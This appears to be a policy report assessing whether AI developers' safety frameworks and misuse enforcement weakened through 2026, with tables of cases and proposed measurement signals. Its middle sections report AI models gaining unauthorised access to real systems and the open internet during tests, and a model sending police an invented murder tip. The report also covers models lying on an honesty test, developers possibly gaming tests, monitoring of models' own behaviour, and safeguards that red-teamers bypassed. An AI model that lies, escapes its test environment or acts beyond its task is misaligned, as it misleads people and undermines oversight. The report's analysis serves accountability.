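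Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a separate document for legal purposes. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy a California law on frontier AI before the law took effect. Gallagher criticises the framework for defining levels of risk without attaching binding protections to them. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its main framework to the new legal requirements. Keeping a separate legal document means a company can comply fully with the law and still change its more ambitious promises whenever it likes.

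### What happened when OpenAI's rule applied

OpenAI's promise to halt development was tested in August 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

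On 7 August OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have reached that level. A few weeks earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company responded to both events. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. It also stopped a significant number of research jobs involving Astra until they could meet stricter security requirements.

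The halt was only partial, because some work on Astra continued under the new requirements. But OpenAI didn't formally place Astra at the Critical level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, so it can argue that the rule didn't apply before then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework at the same time. Rewriting a rule just as it starts to apply deserves suspicion, though the announced changes were stricter.

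### Rules for customers

AI developers have loosened their usage policies most clearly on military use. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI, for example, deleted its policy's ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

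Whether this change is bad depends on what one thinks of the armed forces involved. Judged by the old rules, though, it is clearly decay, because the companies now sell what they used to forbid. Anthropic still limits use for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model.

Those limits may be hard to enforce, because a developer that doesn't know how a customer used its model has to take the customer's word that it followed the rules. When asked about an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Anthropic's model, but maintained that the use didn't violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

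Under its safety framework, OpenAI used to test whether a new model was dangerously good at persuading people, for instance in political propaganda. In April 2025 it decided to handle persuasion through its usage rules instead, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying with its products and investigating misuse after release. An outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test in advance. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake. OpenAI now depends more on catching propagandists after they have started using the model.

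In October 2026 OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. It now bases the document on five values, including honesty and minimising harm, and has dropped much of the detailed guidance on style but kept its firm limits. OpenAI argues that capable models need judgment in situations that specific instructions don't cover. That may well produce better answers, but a broad value is harder to test than a specific prohibition, because reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer violates it.

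A company's internal rules can also be much looser than its published ones. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which legal, policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies.

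Nothing in that report suggests the standards had once been stricter, so this is a bad rule that Meta corrected under pressure, not one that became looser over time. But it weakens any argument that relies on published policies alone, because Meta's public rules didn't show what its chatbots could say to a child.

### Teams and computing power

OpenAI has closed safety teams more than once. In 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. That October it disbanded another team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for very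 capable AI.

Neither team's job was to catch customers who misuse ChatGPT, so the closures don't show that enforcement against misuse weakened. They are better evidence that OpenAI found it easy to reverse a promise about long-term research.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, the month the company released its new policy. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions". However, one resignation is weak evidence of a decline in safety staffing, and Anthropic's later transfers of technical staff to safety work are evidence against it.

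The experts who graded xAI for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI also didn't return the institute's survey, for the first time since the index began. It may have safety staff the institute couldn't see, but the survey was an easy opportunity to describe a substantial team if it had one.

Spending on computing power for monitoring has grown, at least at OpenAI. The company used to concentrate its monitoring on the research it considered riskiest. After the Hugging Face break-in, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects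 them to pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. That is a large amount, and much more than the 3% in the earlier example of a small classifier backed by a large one. However, the monitoring protects against the model's own behaviour during research, not against customers. By November OpenAI was also monitoring most external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

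Judging the resources for enforcement against misuse requires knowing how many people investigate it and how quickly the number of requests is growing, which news about departures doesn't show. If a team doubles in size while requests quadruple, it has half as many people per request.

### Did companies follow their own frameworks?

The best-documented dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required.

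The missing safeguards were against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also carry out long tasks without human direction, an ability it had no robust way to measure. According to Gallagher, both Adler and Mowshowitz concluded the wording was not ambiguous.

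The framework's text mostly supports the critics. Its list of requirements for a High cybersecurity rating includes safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and mentions no further condition. OpenAI's reading has some basis, since the description of the risk beside that list refers to long-range autonomy. But even on that reading, OpenAI didn't know whether the condition applied. If a company can't measure a dangerous ability, the cautious course is to assume the model has it.

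OpenAI therefore decided a doubtful case in favour of releasing its product, and no one independent could overrule it. This is evidence that OpenAI loosely applied a promise about its own conduct. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex did any harm or that OpenAI allowed more misuse by customers.

xAI's case is simpler. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against releasing any model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model may be a greater danger when it can act on a computer. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%. It may really have been more honest, but a developer that needs a particular score can also train towards the test.

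The argument about Google concerns a missing evaluation. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluation of the older model still applied, then added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this model. If Google did run the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise, but users had no way to check during that week.

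### Harmful images and conversations

At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X first limited image generation to paying users, then said in mid-January that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

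xAI's written rules already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, so this was a failure of enforcement. It is harder to say that enforcement had decayed. X had made it very easy to edit other people's photographs, which gave users a new way to break the rules, and the number of attempts rose enormously. Without knowing how many requests Grok refused before and during those 11 days, nobody can calculate whether the share it blocked went up or down. What seems clear is that xAI released a tool without adequate protection and fixed it only after a public outcry.

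The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI, alleging that it removed self-harm safeguards in the years before his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI once instructed ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide, but from May 2024 instructed it to stay in such conversations and encourage the user to seek help. In February 2025, they say, OpenAI took suicide off its list of prohibited subjects and instructed the model to take care with it instead.

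OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The change in the guidelines could also have had a good motive, since a flat refusal may leave a desperate person feeling more alone. The written rule would then be looser but better for many users, provided the model responded with care. The court will have to examine whether it did. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a new model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations about mental health. OpenAI judged the answers by its own standards, and the improvement doesn't show whether they had got worse in 2024. The states' suits against OpenAI may bring out more internal evidence.

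### Safeguards that became stronger

Protection against biological weapons is the best evidence of improvement. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable models, including classifiers that check requests and answers for dangerous biology and chemistry. The company says its original policy forced it to develop them, and that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers.

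Independent tests support the claim that such protections can work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse. They needed more than seven hours to do the same for another model released six months later.

The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a skilled and patient attacker probably could too. But hours of failed attempts would deter many people and give the developer more time to notice and ban the account. The result comes from comparing two models in one field, and the institute found that protection varied widely between companies and types of misuse, so it doesn't show that safeguards against fraud or harassment improved by a similar amount.

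In its current policy, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as" its first version, which rules out switching them off. But classifiers that only meet this fixed minimum will probably catch less as attackers learn, as happens with an old spam filter. Anthropic says it will keep assessing the threat but acknowledges that it can't guarantee results against attackers who adapt.

In the same month that it introduced the stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered theft of a model's weights by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that attackers were more likely to get past the classifiers than to steal the model.

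Developers have also limited who can use their most capable models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser. In June 2026, Anthropic made Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, generally available, but within days the US government ordered the model suspended on national security grounds. Developers that restrict access voluntarily sacrifice sales, but the decision isn't always theirs, as with Fable 5.

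The Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with publishing regular reports on the malicious users it has stopped. The reports help investigators at other companies and show that somebody at OpenAI is looking for abuse. Like Meta's count of removed scam ads, they don't show how much abuse OpenAI missed.

### Are developers measuring less?

Some measurements have weakened. OpenAI no longer tests new models for dangerous persuasion before release. The Future of Life Institute assessed flagship models from nine companies and found that none of the companies had run a controlled trial of how much those models help people cause harm. It also found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

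Anthropic's February 2026 policy also introduced a requirement to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, but they point out that Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work. In July Anthropic stopped giving the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees and promises to disclose when it has cut something from the public version.

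In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from within the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). It also wants structured safety documentation before any major reinforcement learning run continues (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). Both plans are too new to have produced much evidence.

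The table compares each company with its own earlier rules or conduct. "Development" covers promises about building and releasing models, and "use" covers what people do with models and how the models respond to people.

| Case | Layer | Development or use | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Written rule | Development | Weakened |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases | Written rule | Development | Weakened |
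| Bans on military use at four developers | Written rule | Use | Weakened |
| OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec | Written rule | Use | Unclear |
| Meta's chatbot rules on children | Written rule | Use | Strengthened after exposure |
| Safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Resources | Both | Unclear |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own models | Resources and action | Development | Strengthened |
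| OpenAI's response to Astra | Action | Development | Strengthened |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Action | Development | Weakened |
| xAI's limit on lying | Action | Development | Weakened |
| Grok's sexualised images | Action | Use | Unclear: very weak, then tightened |
| OpenAI's handling of self-harm | Written rule and action | Use | Unclear |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | Action | Use | Strengthened |
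| Restricted access to the most capable models | Action | Use | Strengthened |
| OpenAI's persuasion tests before release | Measurement | Use | Weakened |
| Google's evaluation of Deep Think | Measurement | Development | Unclear |
| Anthropic's regular risk reports | Measurement | Both | Strengthened |

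## Which signals would reveal weakening enforcement at an AI developer?

A signal is a measurement that would change if enforcement weakened. One example is the share of requests for sexualised images that Grok refused, which outsiders don't know.

The earliest signals tend to be indirect. A developer may cut its misuse investigators months before any extra abuse gets through, but the cut may also turn out to be harmless. A rise in successful misuse is much more direct evidence, but by then people may already have been hurt. Each signal in the table is based on something that happened at a platform.

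| Signal | Platform precedent | Who can observe it | How early it moves | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in policy text | Meta's looser hate speech rules | Anyone | When practice changes, or never | Clearer wording |
| Safety staff and computing budget relative to usage | X's loss of four-fifths of its safety engineers | The developer; outsiders see some departures | Months before more abuse gets through | Better software does the same work |
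| A revenue guardrail on enforcement | Meta's 0.15% limit | Staff, and courts that order disclosure | Before the decisions it affects | Worry about banning honest customers |
| Action thresholds, and exemptions for large customers | The 500 strikes Meta allowed some big spenders | The developer | Immediately | A more accurate classifier; customers with a proven need |
| Response time, and share of valid reports rejected | X's slower replies; the 96% of reports Meta ignored or rejected | The developer; people who file reports see their own cases | Within weeks | A sudden flood of reports |
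| Prevalence of misuse in random samples | Meta's figures for violent content | The developer | After abuse gets through | More attempts; a change in labelling |
| Delay between an incident and its detection | A hacked Facebook account that advertised a scam for about a month | The developer; sometimes the victim | Late | A deeper search that finds old incidents |
| Repeated outside tests | Google's vanished warnings, which repeated searches revealed | Anyone with access to the model | At the next round of tests | A deliberate policy change; random variation |

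Policy text is the easiest signal to watch. According to Gallagher, the Midas Project publishes the changes and breaches it finds on a public dashboard called Watchtower. But some changes to the text don't affect enforcement, and trackers can report changes that never happened. On 26 July 2026 an automated tracker recorded two modified sentences in OpenAI's usage policies, although the old and new texts were identical, as ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026) acknowledges. The tracker's previous alert was about a language menu. Watching the text would also miss cases where enforcement weakens while the policy stays the same, as probably happened when Meta disbanded its China team.

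A revenue guardrail would be good evidence of a company's motives, but it may sit in a planning document for years without blocking any enforcement. The number of bans that staff proposed and managers rejected because of lost revenue is more informative. Cuts to staff and computing budgets are hard to interpret because they do affect operations but may not change how much abuse gets through.

Response times were useful at X, but they will probably be less useful for AI developers, since most victims of misuse never find out which model to complain about. The remaining four signals are the strongest because they measure what happens to misuse whether or not anyone complains.

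### Misuse in random samples

A developer that runs its own models can count attempted abuse, which platforms find difficult. It would randomly sample conversations from all its traffic, including those its safeguards blocked, and have experts or a well-tested language model label each one under the usage policy.

Suppose a sample of 100,000 conversations contains 150 that break the policy, and the safeguards stopped 120 of them, or 80%. If the safeguards stopped only 105 of 150 violations in the next sample, the share has fallen to 70%. That is about the smallest drop the developer could distinguish from chance with two samples of this size.

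Changes in labelling can distort the comparison, as they apparently did for nudity on Instagram when Meta retrained its reviewers. The developer can guard against this by keeping a few hundred old conversations and having every new labeller, human or machine, relabel them. If a new labeller finds 20% more violations in those conversations, a similar rise in the next sample doesn't mean misuse increased.

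Random samples are nearly useless for detecting the rarest and worst misuse. If users ask for help with a biological weapon in one conversation in ten million, a sample of 100,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of containing none. The developer also has to report each type of misuse separately, or a fall in spam could hide a rise in serious fraud.

Sampling whole accounts helps catch abusers who spread a project over many conversations, but not those who spread it over several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly caught groups that seemed to be using several developers' models.

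### Thresholds and exemptions

Published action thresholds are hard to compare over time because a new classifier may give the same request a different probability. A developer can avoid this problem by testing each new combination of classifier and threshold on the same labelled requests, then publishing the share of harmful requests and the share of legitimate requests that each combination blocks.

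Even those figures exclude traffic that never reaches the classifier. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of the dangerous requests it sees, but a fifth of all traffic bypasses it. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across traffic, the developer blocks 72% of them. If abusers discover the exempt route and send half of their requests through it, the developer blocks only 45%. The classifier's measured block rate is 90% in both cases.

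Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without its biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in a safety report that corrected an earlier one.

The same report describes a second failure on the same contractor platforms, in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used it for things outside their work. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology.

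Anthropic's own monitoring hadn't found the contractors' access. The company learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took the models' weights or reached customers' data. Testing the classifiers would have revealed neither failure, because the problem was where Anthropic used them, not how well they worked. A useful signal would therefore be the share of traffic that each safeguard covers, with a reason for every exemption.

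Some exemptions are sensible. For example, a vaccine laboratory may need answers that the biology classifier would block, and the developer can check who works there. An exemption is more suspicious when the customer differs from others only in how much it pays.

To test for favouritism, a developer could compare how often it bans large and small accounts that have the same share of rule-breaking requests. If it bans 60% of the small ones within a month and only 15% of the large ones, it may be sparing the large ones because of the revenue they bring in. But the gap may also arise because a large customer can have thousands of employees, and the developer asked it to remove one offender instead of cutting off everyone. The developer should count such a removal as enforcement, provided it checks that the offender has gone.

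### How long an incident goes unnoticed

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic says it told them on 8 October.

Claude sent police a false tip about a murder during an automated test run by Anthropic, not because a customer had misused the model. In the test, Claude had to think up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about the murder. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide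 Tip* (2026) adds that Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and the website never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

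The false tip gives an unusually precise measurement of how long a harmful action can go unnoticed in a developer's own records, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic's enforcement against misuse has weakened. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, which reflects its monitoring, and then nine days to tell the police, which reflects how it handles what it finds. Anthropic said it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. A developer should report the two delays separately, because one could get shorter while the other gets longer.

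Anthropic found other incidents by searching old records. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic also scanned about 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

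The average delay between an incident and its detection can rise because monitoring has improved. A thorough search may find an incident from seven months ago that a quick search would have missed, which makes the developer look worse. A developer that searches only the last 30 days of its records will never report a delay longer than 30 days, so its average can fall because it is searching less. The average also leaves out incidents that nobody has found.

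Planted incidents avoid this problem. Staff outside the monitoring team would use test accounts to break the usage policy in realistic but harmless ways, then record how many cases the monitors catch within a day, a week and a month. The cases have to be about equally difficult each time. If the monitors found 90 of 100 within a week in spring and only 70 in autumn, detection has almost certainly got worse, however old the real incidents are.

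Anthropic has made several changes since the summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that recognises when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action and alerts a person. The classifier could cut the delay to seconds for the attempts it recognises, but it would probably not have caught the police tip, because that test was supposed to use live web pages.

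After finding the tip, Anthropic built more tools and tested them on the cases it had disclosed. The tools blocked all of them, which is encouraging, but a new filter should catch the incidents that prompted it. Planted incidents of other kinds would be a harder test. In the meantime, Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents this kind of incident without anyone having to detect it.

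### Repeating the same outside test

Outside testers can check for weakening enforcement without a developer's records. They can keep a secret set of requests that a model should refuse and, every few months, send the whole set through the product that customers use. People who don't know which round an answer comes from then judge whether the model refused. Testing the product matters because a separate classifier may block an answer that the model would give.

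The set has to be large enough. Suppose a model correctly refused 95% of the requests last time, and the testers want to notice if this falls to 90%. They usually accept a 5% significance level, which means that if nothing has changed, chance alone will produce an apparent change in one comparison out of twenty. They also want 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. A standard formula gives the number of prompts they need in each round:

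n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the fall. With 430 prompts per round, the testers would expect about 22 failures in the first round and 43 in the second. Detecting a smaller fall, from 95% to 93%, would take about 2,200 prompts per round.

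These prompts have to be independent, so a test with thousands of them can be much weaker than its size suggests if many are rewordings of the same requests. For example, if the testers write 43 requests in ten versions each, and the model tends to treat versions of the same request alike (a correlation of 0.5), the 430 prompts provide about as much information as 78 independent ones.

Frequent testing also creates false alarms. With 12 independent comparisons a year at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one apparent change is 46% even if the safeguards never change. Testers should repeat a surprising round with fresh prompts before accusing a developer of weakening enforcement.

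Some real falls in refusals are deliberate, because a developer may decide that a model should discuss a subject it used to refuse, as OpenAI did with suicide. The testers can tell a looser rule from weaker enforcement of the same rule by judging the answers under both the old and the new policy. They should also publish results for each kind of misuse, since 430 prompts spread over ten kinds leave only 43 for each.

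A set of ordinary prompts doesn't measure how well a safeguard resists a skilled attacker. The UK AI Security Institute measured this better by timing how long its experts needed to get around a safeguard. But a few expert attacks give a much less precise average than hundreds of prompts, so both tests are worth running.

### Why wrongly refused requests matter

A model that refuses everything would be useless, but it would score 100% on a test made only of harmful requests. Testers therefore also need a set of legitimate requests, including some that resemble misuse, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer asking how to fix a security flaw.

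The second set also helps to explain a change in the first:

| Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Fewer | The developer requires more certainty before it blocks |
| Fewer | The same or more | The safeguards have got worse |
| More | More | The developer requires less certainty before it blocks |
| The same or more | Fewer | The safeguards have got better |

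A developer that loosens its safeguards may well announce only that it now refuses fewer legitimate requests. Meta did much the same in 2025 when it publicised a fall in mistaken removals. Judging whether users are better off also requires knowing how many more harmful requests now succeed.

Small changes in the rate of wrongful refusals take many prompts to detect. Testers need about 2,300 legitimate requests per round to notice a rise from 1% to 2%. Such requests are easy to collect because most of what people ask is harmless.

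### What developers publish now

The main enforcement figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish do not regularly include any of the four strongest signals. They mostly count actions, such as bans and reports, and counts are easy to misread.

A developer can ban more accounts without enforcing its rules more strictly. Suppose it bans 1.0 million accounts in one half-year and 1.2 million in the same period a year later, while its user base doubles from 100 million to 200 million. Bans have fallen from 10 per thousand users to 6, a drop of 40%. The developer may be missing more of the abuse, or abuse may be less common among its users, perhaps because many of the new ones are office workers whose employers signed them up.

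| | Before | After, if enforcement weakened | After, if abuse became rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Abusive accounts | 1.25 million | 2.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Banned accounts | 1.0 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share caught | 80% | 48% | 80% |
| Abusive accounts still active | 0.25 million | 1.3 million | 0.3 million |

The ban counts are identical in the last two columns, but a random check of active accounts would distinguish the two cases. A check of 10,000 accounts would find about 65 abusive ones if enforcement had weakened and about 15 if abuse had become rarer.

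Anthropic's real figures have changed far more than this. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, the first period in its series. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The appeals figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, which copied them from Anthropic's site.

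| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans fell by 37% in early 2025, when it was presumably gaining users. By itself, that drop would be a reason to ask whether enforcement had weakened. A year later the count had risen more than sixteenfold, which is hard to explain by user growth alone. Anthropic may have got much better at detecting abuse, or someone may have created millions of fake accounts that were easy to catch. Anthropic doesn't publish its number of users or how common misuse is alongside these counts, so outsiders can't tell why the number of bans changed.

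Some bans are also for reasons other than misuse. In August 2025, Anthropic described its enforcement as a response to breaches of its usage policy. By January 2026, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The change may only have clarified existing practice. But Anthropic bans people for creating accounts from unsupported locations, so a campaign against those accounts could multiply the total number of bans without affecting fraud. Separate counts for each reason would make this visible.

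Successful appeals rose even faster than bans. Anthropic overturned about 1.2 of every thousand bans in late 2025 and 3.7 in early 2026. That suggests it banned more people by mistake, though it may also have begun to judge appeals more generously. The number of mistaken bans is probably higher than the number overturned, since only about 3.5% of banned users appealed.

Developers also publish how many child-safety reports they send. American companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. OpenAI sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, 69% more than the 75,027 it sent a year earlier.

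OpenAI sent only 947 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2024, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The number rose 79-fold over the following year, partly because each report covered less content. The 947 reports covered 3,252 pieces of content, or more than three each, while the 2025 reports covered about one each. The amount of content reported rose 23-fold, which is still enormous. More image uploads, better detection and more abuse could all have contributed, and OpenAI may also report the same user or image more than once. Google doesn't identify how many of its reports involve AI, so its figures can't be used for comparison.

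Anthropic's version is more informative because it separates reports by detection method. Of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploads with known illegal images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Matching works much the same from year to year, so it gives a rough idea of how many people are trying to upload such material. If the classifier's reports fell sharply while matches held steady, the classifier might be getting weaker. But the database of known images keeps growing, so matching finds material that once only the classifier could. This would also lower the ratio of classifier reports to matches, even if the classifier worked as well as before.

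OpenAI doesn't publish a ban count on its transparency page, but it does describe operations it has disrupted. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers cases including romance scams and four covert influence operations. In the accompanying announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI notes that such groups typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. OpenAI chooses which cases to include, but the reports would still reveal more about its enforcement if OpenAI added how long each group was active before being noticed and how many banned groups came back. Its 2025 report described one influence operation, probably from Russia, that had returned.

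European law has produced some more standardised figures. Anthropic fills in official templates on its own detection and on user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), and OpenAI publishes reports under the same law. Anthropic's reports cover only certain features of Claude, but a fixed template at least makes it harder to change a definition from one year to the next. Consistency of definitions is the weakest point of Anthropic's ban counts.

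## Who can check these signals, and how can they be gamed?

The number of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram alarmed Japanese regulators in 2024, and Meta feared that Japan would soon make it verify every advertiser. Its staff realised that the regulators were judging the company by how many scams they found when they searched the Ad Library, Meta's public database of the ads on its platforms.

Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to look for scam ads. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to internal documents cited in Reuters stories republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". In the last week of the effort they found fewer than 100 scam ads, and none in the final four days. A prominent legislator told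 a news outlet that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't require verification.

Staff described this work as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. Meta added it to a global "playbook" for dealing with regulators. It used the playbook in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand, and built keyword lists for each country. Meta also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which hid scams it had already blocked. Its systems rechecked every ad that a new search turned up. Managers proposed eventually removing the keyword search, but Meta kept it because it feared how regulators would react.

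Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called this practice "regulatory theater". Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said there was nothing misleading about it, because Meta deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. He is partly right, since nobody could lose money to those ads any more. But he also said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform, and the number found in the library can fall much faster than the number on the platform. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' searches find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the searches find none, but the platform has only 5% fewer.

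When a company can predict how outsiders will measure its enforcement, the result partly measures how well it prepared. An AI developer could train its model to refuse the requests in a well-known public test, or apply stricter filters to accounts it knows belong to testers. Even if the developer doesn't mean to cheat, its engineers will fix the failures that testers report every year, and the test will gradually stop showing how well the developer handles other abuse.

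### Measurements that are harder to game

It is hard for a company to prepare for a random sample that someone else chooses. An auditor could pick the conversations or ads after the audited period has ended, when it is too late to clean them up. A random sample of the ads shown in Japan could have caught any of the other 9,500 scams in the example, but the regulators would have needed Meta's cooperation or a legal order to get one.

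Undisclosed test accounts show how a company behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested. Propellerfish, the consultancy that Meta hired to study Chinese advertising, sent a mystery shopper to a specialist in placing ads, who said, "Violation or not, it doesn't make much difference for us." Testers could send an AI developer's model the same harmful requests from accounts the developer knows about and from accounts it doesn't. If the model refuses 95% of the requests from the known accounts and 85% from the others, the developer is probably treating testers differently. About 140 independent requests from each group would detect a gap that large four times out of five.

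A developer that enforces its rules will also ban some of the test accounts. The testers should count those bans as successes, and they need an agreement that protects them without revealing which accounts are theirs. An auditor could tell the developer that a test will take place during the year and hand over the list of accounts afterwards.

Fixed definitions prevent a company from improving a figure by changing what it counts. For example, hiding inactive ads in the Ad Library made searches return fewer scams, even if the number on the platform stayed the same. A company with a good reason to change a definition can report the figure under both definitions for a year.

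Raw data lets outsiders check the company's calculations and try their own definitions. If Meta had published the date and text of every ad it removed, researchers could have noticed that deletions in Japan clustered around a few celebrity names. An AI developer could release a labelled random sample without the conversations, giving only the type of misuse, the date, the account size and the developer's response. Outsiders would still have to trust the labels unless someone independent had checked them.

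### Access, independence and power

No single group of checkers has everything it needs:

| Checker | What they can see | Independence | Power to compel |
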